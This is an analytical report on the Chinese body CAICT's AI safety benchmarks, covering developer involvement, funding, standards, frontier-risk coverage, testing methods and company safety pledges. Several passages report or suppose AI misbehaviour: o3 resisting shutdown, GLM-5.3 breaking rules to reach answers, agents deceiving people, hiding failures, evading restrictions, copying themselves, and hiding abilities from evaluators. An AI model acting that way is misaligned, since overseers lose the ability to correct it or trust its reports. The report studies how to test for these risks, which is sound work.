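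CAICT argues that long-term benchmark data can help the government make industrial policy. Companies may therefore want their models to do well on the benchmarks, even if the public never sees their individual scores. There is no evidence here that taking part has earned any company better treatment from MIIT.

### When developers help write the test

If a developer helps design a test of its own model, it can make the test easier. It might argue against including images because its model handles them badly, or suggest a cut-off for "high risk" just above the model's score. If it has seen the questions, it can train the model to refuse them. CAICT doesn't name its partners, so outsiders can't tell how many of them also had models tested.

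CAICT would probably write worse tests without developers' help. A company whose chatbot has millions of users may see a new jailbreak long before a government laboratory does. It can also provide a version of its product without filters, so that testers can tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. Foreign benchmarks involve companies for similar reasons, and MLCommons is an industry consortium.

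These are good reasons to ask developers for attacks and access, but not to show them the final questions or let them set the cut-offs. When CAICT tests a partner's model, it could leave out the questions that partner wrote. If 30 partners had each written an equal share of the million items, this would exclude only about 3% of the bank. It is unclear whether CAICT does anything like this.

The joint test of DeepSeek-R1 raises the opposite problem, because a company can also benefit from making a competitor look bad. Ant develops its own large models, including Ling-1T, and is affiliated with Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek. CAICT keeps most scores anonymous but named DeepSeek in this result. This doesn't mean the 6% figure for sensitive reasoning is wrong. R1 is open, so other researchers could check the figure if CAICT and Ant published their prompts.

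CAICT has a conflict of interest. It leads the Alliance, recruits companies for its tests and then judges their products, so it has a reason not to embarrass them.

Some outside observers have also worked with CAICT. In March 2024, Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. The newsletter has still criticised CAICT's work, pointing out that the published results had become narrower in 2025 and that the tests announced for early 2026 covered only part of the new framework.

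### Who pays?

It is unclear who pays for the safety tests. The closest evidence is CAICT's registration instructions for a non-safety assessment of AI platforms for marketing and customer service. They give applicants a QR code and a deadline of 30 June 2026, but no price. CAICT may discuss fees with applicants later, or it may not charge any.

CAICT doesn't need an applicant for benchmark rounds on open models, so it probably covers the cost itself or shares it with partners. Testing fifteen coding models on thousands of items takes computing power and staff time, even if the models are free to download.

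Who pays for testing affects CAICT's incentives. If applicants pay, CAICT has a reason to keep the pass mark achievable, because companies won't pay repeatedly for certificates they can't get. If MIIT pays, CAICT depends less on applicants but more on a ministry whose job is to develop the industry. Publishing the fees and the share of applicants who fail would help customers judge how seriously to take a certificate.

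### Has a result ever changed a product?

There is no known case of a CAICT safety result delaying a release, leading a developer to fix a model, or forcing a company to withdraw a product. ChinAI and AI Safety in China report none in their coverage of the tests, and CAICT mentions none in its January 2026 survey. Such cases may have gone unreported, since companies rarely announce that a failed test has delayed a product, or the Chinese-language press may have covered some.

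The nearest example is the OpenClaw patch, which came from security research and not from a benchmark score or an assessment.

The consequences of a result are hard to trace when CAICT reports scores without naming the models. ChinAI reproduced detailed results for the two coding models that CAICT rated high risk, but did not name them. To show that a result had led to changes to a model, CAICT would have to name the model, identify the new version, and test both versions on the same items.

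Even then, an improvement wouldn't prove that the test had caused it. The 11 platforms that offered DeepSeek-R1 became more reliable while CAICT was monitoring them, but CAICT attributes this to better engineering by companies facing a surge in demand. Similarly, a developer might make its coding model safer because of a customer complaint or a new law.

CAICT's tests are voluntary, so a bad score doesn't by itself stop a company from launching a product. The government's compulsory filing process has more power. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares it to a licensing regime and reports that 302 generative AI systems had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The filing process covers content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. It is unclear whether the officials who handle the filings look at CAICT's results.

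The law is apparently less demanding about frontier risks. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). They mainly rely on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". A developer that got an alarming result from CAICT would therefore have a lot of freedom in deciding how to respond.

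The 2025 coding test may also have shaped CAICT's own work, since coding safety is among the 2026 assessments. A developer that wants the coding safety certificate now has a reason to address the weaknesses CAICT found, as long as CAICT is willing to fail applicants.

### From tests to standards

CAICT's tests would matter more if they became part of official standards. A standard could require every laboratory to run a safety test in the same way, and a regulator or large customer could then require a result. The tests could be included in industry standards under MIIT or in national standards drafted by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

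| Project | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark methods for large models | How to run a test like CAICT's | Planned, with no project number, in January 2026 |
| System risk management capability | Probably how well a company finds and controls risks | Has a project number (2024-1353T-YD), but its stage in January 2026 is unclear |
| TC260's AI safety working group, WG9 | National AI safety standards | Established on 20 March 2026; TC260 published its priorities on 4 April |

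The safety benchmark standard was at a very early stage in January. It is the only one of the twenty important AI standards on CAICT's list that has no project number. The general standard for benchmarking large models already had a number from 2024, so the rules for measuring ability were further along than those for measuring safety.

A project number doesn't guarantee quick publication. In 2025, MIIT's AI standards committee collected 176 proposals for new standards, completed 25 drafts for review and submitted 11 standards for final approval. These figures probably cover different standards, so they don't give a success rate, but they suggest that a proposal can take more than a year to become a standard. The committee has begun reviewing proposals as they arrive instead of in batches, so the safety benchmark may have received a project number since January.

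CAICT has also gained a voice in setting national standards. Wei Kai is one of the four vice-chairs of WG9, and according to Concordia AI, he directed CAICT's AI research institute when he presented the AI Safety Benchmark at an international forum in 2024. His position will help him argue for CAICT's methods, but the group may not adopt them.

Other leaders of the group come from organisations with safety tests of their own. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped develop Flames and published SALAD-Bench. CAICT tested the laboratory's InternLM model in 2024. Another vice-chair, Sheng Xiaobao, comes from the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute. In December 2024, that institute and the SuperCLUE group published DSPSafeBench, a security benchmark that includes jailbreaks, according to ChinAI. The remaining vice-chairs come from the national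 cybersecurity emergency team and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

AI Safety in China reports that the priorities TC260 published in April include agent safety, guardrails, data protection, and grading the security of AI applications. They also include "AI security capability maturity assessment", which may be closer to CAICT's company assessments than to its benchmark. They don't include a method for benchmarking large models, but the group was also expected to propose a wider plan for AI safety standards, which could include one.

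At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Before relying on CAICT's scores, foreign governments would need far more information, including how CAICT judges responses and which companies helped write the questions.

TC260's 2024 technical document on safety requirements for generative AI later became a national standard, which CAICT now describes as guidance for companies complying with the government's rules. If CAICT's benchmark also became a national standard, a bad result could affect whether a company can offer its model to the public. The companies that helped write the benchmark would then have helped write a rule for their own products.

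## Do the tests cover frontier risks?

CAICT added frontier risks to its framework in February 2026, but the results known so far cover only peripheral risks, such as malicious code and agents that carry out malicious tasks. Accounts of CAICT's tests include no scores for deception or for a model's ability to escape human control. CAICT ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority in November 2025, which may help explain why these scores are missing.

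### What Benchmark 2.0 added

CAICT released Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026, and AI Safety in China called it the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests yet. It keeps three older dimensions, which the newsletter calls content safety, adversarial safety and application safety, and adds three more:

- **Frontier safety:** model self-awareness, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous domains.
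- **Scenario safety:** the use of AI in particular sectors, such as energy, finance or transport.
- **Agent safety:** agents and the platforms that run them.

The names of the older dimensions don't match the ones CAICT used in January (bottom lines and red lines, social ethics, and data security). "Content safety" may now cover all three, with prompt attacks under adversarial safety, and hallucination and code under application safety.

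The newsletter names four subjects within frontier safety but gives no subcategories, test items or methods, and each subject could cover very different tests. "Loss of control" could mean that an agent ignores an instruction to stop, that a model copies itself to another server, or that a system improves itself faster than people can follow. A tester could check for the first in an afternoon, but there is no agreed test for the third. "Dangerous domains" would normally include chemical and biological weapons, but the newsletter doesn't list the domains.

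Scenario safety depends on where a model is used, because the same fault does more damage in some settings than in others. A bank's chatbot that invents a fee will annoy a customer, but an assistant that gives a grid engineer the wrong switching order could cut off a city's power. CAICT was already offering assessments of models in particular settings by January, so this dimension probably builds on them.

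Adding frontier safety was a change of direction. A month before the release, in its survey of the AI industry, CAICT cited the AI Safety Benchmark as an example of testing for content safety. For frontier risks, it cited the American company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties evaluations to "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. It is unclear whether Benchmark 2.0 has such thresholds, or what CAICT would do if a model crossed one.

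### Which risks have results?

The table separates the risks CAICT has named from the results it has reported. The 2024 column draws on the first round's twelve categories and the August 2024 framework. "None known" means AI Safety in China and ChinAI mention no result in their coverage up to spring 2026. CAICT may have published more results since then.

| Frontier risk | Present in 2024? | Named in Benchmark 2.0? | Result published? |
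|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Partly, as "AI consciousness" | Yes | None known, apart from anti-human tendencies within the overall 2024 scores |
| Deception | No | Yes | None known |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | None known |
| Cyber misuse | No | Probably, as a dangerous domain | Yes, from the 2025 coding test |
| Chemical misuse | Partly, as "dangerous chemicals" | Probably, as a dangerous domain | Only within the overall 2024 scores |
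| Biological misuse | No | Probably, as a dangerous domain | None known |
| Radiological or nuclear misuse | No | Probably, as a dangerous domain | None known |

Cyber misuse is the only frontier risk with detailed results, and CAICT ran that test seven months before it added frontier safety to the framework. The chemical row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a question about dangerous chemicals could concern nerve gas or which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. A model that handled questions about cleaning products well might still help with nerve gas.

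AI Safety in China reported in spring 2026 that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only a subset of the new framework. It was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier and scenario risks. The examples ChinAI picked from the announcement also suggest partial coverage, since none has deception or loss of control in its title. The closest examples are the assessments of coding models and AI smartphones. Results from the June and July testing could fill some of the gaps in the table.

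In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. This is probably the one from the other MIIT institute, so it should not be counted as a result from Benchmark 2.0.

### Three ways to test for a frontier risk

A tester can ask a model what it would do, measure what it is able to do, or watch what it does in a simulated task. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, so it matters which one CAICT uses.

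**Asking** a model what it would do takes the least work. CRiskEval, a Chinese multiple-choice test of stated tendencies, works this way. In an invented example, a tester tells a model that engineers will replace it tomorrow and offers three responses: help with the handover, ask the engineers to reconsider, or hide a copy of itself on another server. Software can score thousands of answers in minutes. Because nobody has to judge open-ended responses, this method avoids one of the main weaknesses of the AI Safety Benchmark.

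However, a model can choose "help with the handover" because it learned in training that people like this answer. A model trying to deceive its testers would have the strongest reason to choose it. A questionnaire therefore can't show that a model isn't deceptive, however many questions it contains.

Alarming answers are hard to interpret too. A model that didn't understand the question and picked at random would choose to hide a copy of itself a third of the time, so a weak model could look more dangerous than a strong one. A tester can catch some of this by repeating the question with the options in a different order. Even a consistent answer may only reflect stories about rebellious machines in the training data. Such tests are still useful for quick screening. For instance, they can show that a new version of a model chooses the dangerous option far more often than the old one.

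**Measuring ability** avoids the problem of insincere answers, at least when a model tries its best. PACEbench, the cyberattack benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, gives models computers to break into and records whether they succeed.

Results from capability tests go out of date quickly. In late 2025, none of the seven models tested on PACEbench got past real defences. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that in October 2026 the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. These tests differ, so their scores can't be compared directly, but anyone relying on the 2025 result would now badly underestimate what models can do.

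A test of ability also can't show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything, and it may even reward bad behaviour. In other tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing code from memory after the testers told it not to, which let it reach correct answers by breaking the rules. Irregular warned that tests that measure only success could overlook this.

**Observing behaviour** in a simulated task tests the risk most directly. In Palisade Research's experiment, which CAICT cites, OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. A questionnaire might have missed this, because o3 could have passed by answering that it would accept shutdown.

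Small numbers of runs leave a lot of uncertainty. By the standard approximation, a result of 7 in 100 runs means the true rate plausibly lies between 2% and 12%. Rarer behaviour can take thousands of runs to detect, and each run may involve dozens of steps and a simulated computer system. As in other tests, the model may also behave better than it would in real use.

### Which kind does CAICT use?

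CAICT has used all three to some extent, but mostly for ordinary harms. The table classifies its tests by what is known about them.

| CAICT item | Kind of test | Basis for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human inclinations and appeals for rights, 2024 | Asking | A question-and-answer test can record only what the model says about itself |
| Dangerous chemicals, 2024 | Observing, in a very simple form | The model either gives dangerous information or doesn't |
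| Coding models, 2025 | Measuring ability, mixed with refusals | CAICT looked at whether the attack code worked |
| On-device agents, early 2026 | Observing | CAICT examined whether agents refused malicious tasks |
| Self-awareness, Benchmark 2.0 | Unknown | Asking would be easiest, but would give weak evidence |
| Deception, Benchmark 2.0 | Unknown | Only observation would give strong evidence |
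| Loss of control, Benchmark 2.0 | Unknown | A good test would need both ability and observation |
| Misuse in dangerous domains, Benchmark 2.0 | Unknown | Probably ability and refusals, as in the coding test |

A simple question-and-answer test can work quite well for misuse, because the answer itself is the harmful output. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the tester doesn't need to simulate anything else. An expert does have to check the instructions, since a confidently worded but wrong recipe may be useless to an attacker.

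Testing for deception is different because the tester has to know something that the model might hide. For example, a tester could ask an agent to total a company's sales from three files, one of which is too damaged to open. An honest agent would report the problem, while a deceptive one would make up the missing figures and present the total as complete. The tester can compare the total with the readable files and check whether the agent tried to open the damaged one, which helps to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

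CAICT's results support tests of this kind. If CAICT had examined only what phone agents wrote, it would have found little harmful content and might have called them safe. It found the problem by checking whether they refused malicious tasks.

CAICT seems to understand the difficulty. In its January survey, it wrote that large models are still mostly evaluated by "exam" and that research on realistic tests in changing environments had only just begun. It was describing the field's tests of ability, but the same applies to safety tests. In its outlook, it called for tests that examine a model's internal workings. Such tests could be especially useful for detecting deception, because they wouldn't depend on the model telling the truth. It is unclear whether Benchmark 2.0 includes any.

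CAICT could begin with experiments that others have designed. Its survey lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B among the models that have shown an ability to copy themselves. Qwen models are open, and CAICT has tested many of them for other purposes, so it could try to repeat the result without asking permission.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control "medium-low"

In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology. The table shows the four levels as AI Safety in China describes them.

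| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The risk already appears in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI |
| Low | Limited in some cases | Not stated | Low in some cases | AI applications in emerging fields that are still at the proof-of-concept stage |

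Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. CAICT added that AGI's risks deserved long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI abilities advanced. "Medium-low" therefore meant that other risks should come first, not that developers could ignore loss of control.

The same report divided model-level frontier risks into "alignment resistance", presumably resistance to training meant to make a model follow human intentions, and self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness was AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is a poor example, because computers constantly exchange information in forms that people can't read, and agents might do so because it is faster.

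#### The case for the ranking

A testing body has limited staff and money, and data leaks are harming people now. If CAICT spent most of its budget testing hypothetical systems, it would have less for testing chatbots that already leak customers' records.

It is also hard to write a good test for a system that doesn't exist yet. A laboratory that designed a loss-of-control test in 2022 might have focused on chatbots and had to start again once agents became common. Waiting until the technology is more mature can avoid a lot of wasted work.

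CAICT's capability data also gives the ranking some support. In January, CAICT listed autonomous learning among the weak points of large models, based on Fangsheng, its capability benchmark. A system that can't learn much by itself is less likely to become too capable for its operators to control. But CAICT also found that planning and decision-making, which would help an agent evade control, were improving quickly from a low level.

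#### The case against it

A very severe risk can deserve priority even if it is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a data leak has a 90% chance of happening in a given year and does 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 0.1% chance and does 10,000 units. Multiplying chance by harm gives an expected harm of 0.9 units for the leak and 10 for loss of control. With these harm figures, loss of control should come first unless its chance is below about 1 in 11,000.

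CAICT could reply that nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the calculation only turns a guess into a number. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to CAICT's judgment that the likelihood is low. So the likelihood is very uncertain, and running tests is one of the best ways to reduce that uncertainty. If CAICT puts off the tests because the risk seems unlikely, it will have little evidence of its own that could show it was wrong.

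If a reliable test for deception takes three years to develop and the systems that need it arrive in two, a body that starts now will be a year late, and one that waits for the systems will be three years late. Such delays matter because a severe loss of control may be impossible to undo, while a company can usually repair a data leak and compensate the victims.

Events since November 2025 give both sides some support. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents powered by Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. But it found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators' control, unlike in some incidents at American companies. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that in September 2026 Australia said an OpenAI agent had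 breached a government health portal.

None of these cases involved the kind of uncontrollable AGI that CAICT ranked as medium-low, but they do suggest that its "loss of control" category is too broad. Agents that deceive people or ignore restrictions already exist, so by CAICT's own criteria they belong near the top of the list, even if a system that escapes human control altogether is still unlikely. Ranking the two separately would have been more useful. CAICT has partly separated them by adding agent safety to the benchmark, though it has not presented the change as a revision of the ranking.

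### The missing weapons

CAICT's November report didn't discuss the risk of AI helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The newsletter AI Safety in China found this surprising because Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. The newsletter doesn't quote his remarks, so it is unclear how specific his warnings were or whether he wanted CAICT to run tests.

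The omission is even harder to explain given the Chinese government's other publications at the time. Three days after CAICT's report, the State Council Information Office released a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and military purposes) "increasingly prominent". The paper also mentioned a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its sections on biological and nuclear weapons didn't mention AI, but the newsletter notes that Chinese government bodies have discussed those risks elsewhere.

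CAICT may have thought that other institutions should run such tests. Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons requires specialists and secure facilities, and publishing the questions could help an attacker. These would be good reasons to keep the details secret, but they don't explain why a 58-page report on AI safety left out the subject. The safety chapter of CAICT's January survey also left it out.

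CAICT's argument about loss of control doesn't work well here either. Weapons misuse takes only a malicious person and a model that has enough knowledge to help and doesn't refuse. It doesn't depend on AGI or on a model having aims of its own. To apply its three criteria, CAICT would have to estimate how close current models are to giving such help, which requires the kind of test that its published results lack.

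Benchmark 2.0 may fix this through its "dangerous domains", so a list of those domains would be one of the most useful details CAICT could publish. Yu's promotion to vice minister at the ministry that oversees CAICT could also help, but there is no evidence yet that he has used the post to press for such tests.

### Has the ranking changed?

There is no clear sign that CAICT has revised its ranking. The safety chapter of its January survey described self-replication, resistance to shutdown and deception, but gave no order of priority. In the survey's outlook, CAICT called for preventing "loss-of-control behaviour". Adding frontier safety to the benchmark a month later suggests that CAICT was taking these risks more seriously, though it could still test them last.

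Official attention to frontier risks has clearly increased outside CAICT. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the cybersecurity standards committee published in September under the guidance of China's internet regulator, includes preventing loss of control among its five principles. Its preface says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development could go beyond what people can predict and control. The tone is noticeably more urgent than CAICT's in November 2025, although CAICT is a separate body and isn't bound to adopt it.

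The framework also has appendices on grading AI risks and managing risks from agents. According to The Indian Express, the framework identifies risks such as models deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and acquiring outside resources without permission. A model that hides its abilities would undermine any test that measures them, including CAICT's coding test. However, the newspaper also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the framework doesn't impose mandatory duties linked to what a model can do.

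CAICT could therefore keep its ranking without breaking any rule, though the people around it may make that harder. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group. According to AI Safety in China, the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting.

### How do other Chinese tests compare?

Three other Chinese evaluations had published more about frontier risks than CAICT by the summer of 2026. They don't all cover the same subjects.

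| Evaluation | Latest known edition | Frontier subjects | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse | None known for these four subjects |
| ForesightSafety Bench | February 2026 | Risky autonomy in agents, AI in science, catastrophic and existential risks | Widespread weaknesses across more than 20 models |
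| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report | February 2026 | Cyber offence, persuasion, deception, self-replication and others | Stronger persuasion by reasoning models; deception highly sensitive to false data |
| Concordia AI's risk monitor | Version 2.0, July 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Risk indices up severalfold; several models past a key threshold |

Beijing-AISI, an AI safety institute in Beijing, has publicly released its ForesightSafety Bench, so other researchers can repeat the tests, which they can't do with CAICT's. The drawback is that public questions can end up in training data. The open and closed benchmarks would complement each other if CAICT published results on the same risks.

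The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has the most detailed methods of the four. The latest version updates the laboratory's tests in five areas and adds 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench. For self-replication, the laboratory now tests whether a model can copy itself with limited resources, which is more realistic than giving it everything it needs. The laboratory also monitored how OpenClaw, popular agent software, behaved on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

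It found that contaminating a model's data with as little as 1–5% false material was enough to affect the results on deception. This matters for testing open models, because a company that adapted one with slightly unreliable data might end up with a more deceptive version than the one CAICT tested. A certificate for the original model would then be a poor guide to the adapted one. The laboratory also proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks, so its work could help developers fix problems as well as find them.

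Concordia AI's monitor is the most useful of the four for following changes over time. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This weakens the case for ranking loss of control below data leaks, because it suggests that developers aren't solving the problem without outside pressure. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Version 2.0 of the platform had just launched, so part of the increase may reflect new tests or a new way of calculating the indices rather than more dangerous models.

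CAICT doesn't need to copy all of this work. It has advantages that the others mostly lack, including the Alliance's large membership, a certificate that companies want, and a place under the ministry responsible for the industry. If CAICT's certification included even a small test of deception, companies seeking it would have a commercial reason to improve, which a research paper may not give them.

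Outside tests are especially important because Chinese developers publish so little about their own testing. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that SemiAnalysis had found no major Chinese developer that released a leading text model along with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Companies may run such tests privately. Z.AI, for instance, delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, according to Reuters. Irregular later found that the model didn't refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

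## What have companies promised, and do the tests check it?

Chinese AI companies have promised through the Alliance to set up safety teams, test models before releasing them, protect data and tell the public about risks. CAICT's tests measure how a model responds, so they can check only a small part of these promises, most of which concern how a company works. No known result shows whether a particular company kept a particular promise.

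### The six commitments of December 2024

CAICT drafted the Safety Commitments, and 17 companies signed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The table summarises the AI Industry Alliance of China's text and lists what each commitment does not specify.

| Commitment | Main promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | Name a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, define "risk baselines", and take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models | How strict the baselines should be |
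| 2. Model safety | Have specialists red-team models before each release or update | How much testing is enough, and what to do after a bad result |
| 3. Data security | Deal with poisoned training data (data that someone has tampered with), encrypt business data, control access to it, and stop models from revealing it | How quickly to act, and how to show that the controls work |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, hire or train people to attempt break-ins, and prepare for emergencies | How often to attempt break-ins |
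| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks | Whether to publish test results |
| 6. Frontier safety research | Study risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings | How much research to do, and whether to act on it |

The looseness matters most for the risk baselines, because each company sets its own. One company could require its chatbot to refuse 99% of requests for help making a bomb, and another could require only 60%. Both would have defined a baseline, so both would have kept that part of the first commitment.

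The second commitment is firmer because it specifies who should do the testing and when. For large models, it prioritizes understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This mixes safety with quality. A model can understand medical questions perfectly, as a hospital needs, and still help someone make a poison. None of the six commitments mentions models helping with cyberattacks or weapons.

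A company can keep the fifth commitment, on transparency, without publishing any test results, as long as it describes its safety measures and its models' limitations. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that Chinese developers published safety tests for only 3.6% of model releases. This low figure doesn't necessarily mean that signatories broke the commitment, and it may include developers that never signed.

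The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the commitments include no penalties or complaints procedure. Concordia AI acknowledged the lack of binding enforcement but still called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. It saw CAICT's follow-up work as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementing them.

### The companies that signed

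The first 17 signatories include most of China's best-known AI developers:

- **Internet and cloud companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business)
- **Telecoms companies:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and Huawei
- **Newer developers of large models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- **Older AI and security companies:** 360, 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime

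Some of these companies are hard to recognise in the English version of the list, which translates their legal names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

Of the five companies with models in the first benchmark round, all but Baichuan were among the first signatories. Moonshot AI wasn't on the first list either, although CAICT's industry survey names its Kimi K2 Thinking among the leading language models of December 2025. Both companies may have signed later. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026, so at least five companies had joined since the first list, but its two reports from that month don't name them.

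It also matters which part of a company signed. China Mobile signed as a group, whereas China Telecom's signatory was a subsidiary. ByteDance's was Volcano Engine, which sells models to business customers. It is unclear whether ByteDance thinks the commitments also bind the teams that develop those models or run its consumer chatbot.

### What the Commitments Framework changed

CAICT released the Commitments Framework on 26 July 2025, at a World AI Conference session in Shanghai hosted by CnAISDA, the network of Chinese AI safety institutions. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government-affiliated think tank, the China Center for Information Industry Development, took part in the release. According to CAICT's announcement, the Framework built on the Safety Commitments by adding international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks.

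The first five commitments are almost identical to the 2024 versions. The sixth has new wording, and the seventh is new.

| Subject | Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Commitments Framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Not mentioned under frontier research | Assess misuse in "frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk scenarios |
| Loss of control | Assess "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications | Not mentioned |
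| Agents and robots | Named as examples of frontier applications | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Assess them in frontier applications | Not mentioned |
| International cooperation | Not mentioned | Join global discussions and share experience of managing risks |
| Public education | Not mentioned | Teach people about AI and help to narrow the digital divide |

The Framework is stronger on misuse than the 2024 text because it asks companies to prevent harm as well as study it. But it doesn't say which fields or scenarios it means, so a "high-risk scenario" could be a terrorist asking about nerve agents or a hospital using a chatbot to prescribe drugs.

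The Framework is weaker on loss of control. In 2024, companies promised to study whether agents could behave in uncontrollable ways, but the 2025 text drops this promise. CAICT may have thought that the general promise to prevent frontier risks covered it. The change fits CAICT's decision four months later to rank loss of control as a "medium-low" priority, but there is no evidence connecting the two.

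A company could easily keep the seventh commitment by sending an engineer to speak about red-teaming at a conference abroad and running a free AI course for pensioners. Both are worth doing, but neither makes the company's models safer.

#### Was DeepSeek absent?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary on CnAISDA, reported that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". Readers could easily take this to mean that DeepSeek had refused to renew its promises.

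DeepSeek's absence from the Framework isn't enough to infer its intentions, because CAICT may never have asked companies to sign individually. The Framework's text presents CnAISDA's members as the bodies launching it, and CAICT's announcement names institutions but no companies. AI Frontiers doesn't list the companies that signed either.

CAICT also wrote that it would put the Framework into practice with "signatory companies", probably meaning those that had signed the 2024 commitments. DeepSeek was one of them. There is no sign that it has withdrawn, and it may have been one of the 18 companies that disclosed their practices that July.

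### Promises about agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by the Alliance. AI Safety in China mentions them as an example of the Alliance's work on agents before OpenClaw became popular, but it doesn't name the companies or describe what they promised.

These commitments could be the easiest of the Alliance's pledges to test, depending on their wording. If a company promises that its agent will always ask before making a payment, a tester can count how often it pays without asking, but a promise only to "strengthen management of agent risks" is too vague to test this way.

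CAICT's anonymous results for on-device agents don't show whether the 13 companies are keeping their promises. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the agents that failed to refuse malicious tasks came from those companies. Even if one did, its maker may not have promised anything about refusals.

In July 2026, a different industry body, the China Internet Association, released a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The first 31 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine. The pact isn't part of the Alliance's program, and nothing suggests that CAICT's tests are meant to check it.

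### What 18 companies disclosed

CAICT asked the signatories to describe, by 15 March 2025, how they were carrying out the commitments. It asked about their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations, according to Concordia AI. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples.

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, which the Alliance put on a website. 17 companies had signed the commitments the previous December, so at least one of the 18 wasn't among the first signatories. According to CAICT's governance report, the practices covered all six commitments and included the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

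The 43 practices average 2.4 per company. If every company had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. A single practice may cover several commitments, but most companies probably left out at least one. CAICT's report doesn't break the 43 down by company or commitment, though the website may.

The report also describes practices at several signatories. It doesn't say whether these examples came from the disclosures, but they give an idea of how much such descriptions can prove:

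- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure and services.
- Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety.
- iFlytek reviews the code of its training platform and other systems, and attempts to break into them.
- A Tencent laboratory has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses.

The iFlytek example comes closest to matching the fourth commitment. CAICT lists the kinds of flaw that iFlytek looks for, such as ways for a user to reach data without permission, but gives no dates, number of flaws or time taken to fix them. The commitment is to test regularly, and readers can't tell whether iFlytek does so or has tested its systems only once.

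Descriptions of safety teams have a similar weakness. In the same report, CAICT warns that AI safety in a large company usually belongs to one business department, although managing it also requires the IT, research and legal departments, and that a small department struggles to get a large company to act. A company can have a safety team on its organisation chart and still ignore its advice. It would be more useful to know how often the team asked to delay a release and how often the company agreed.

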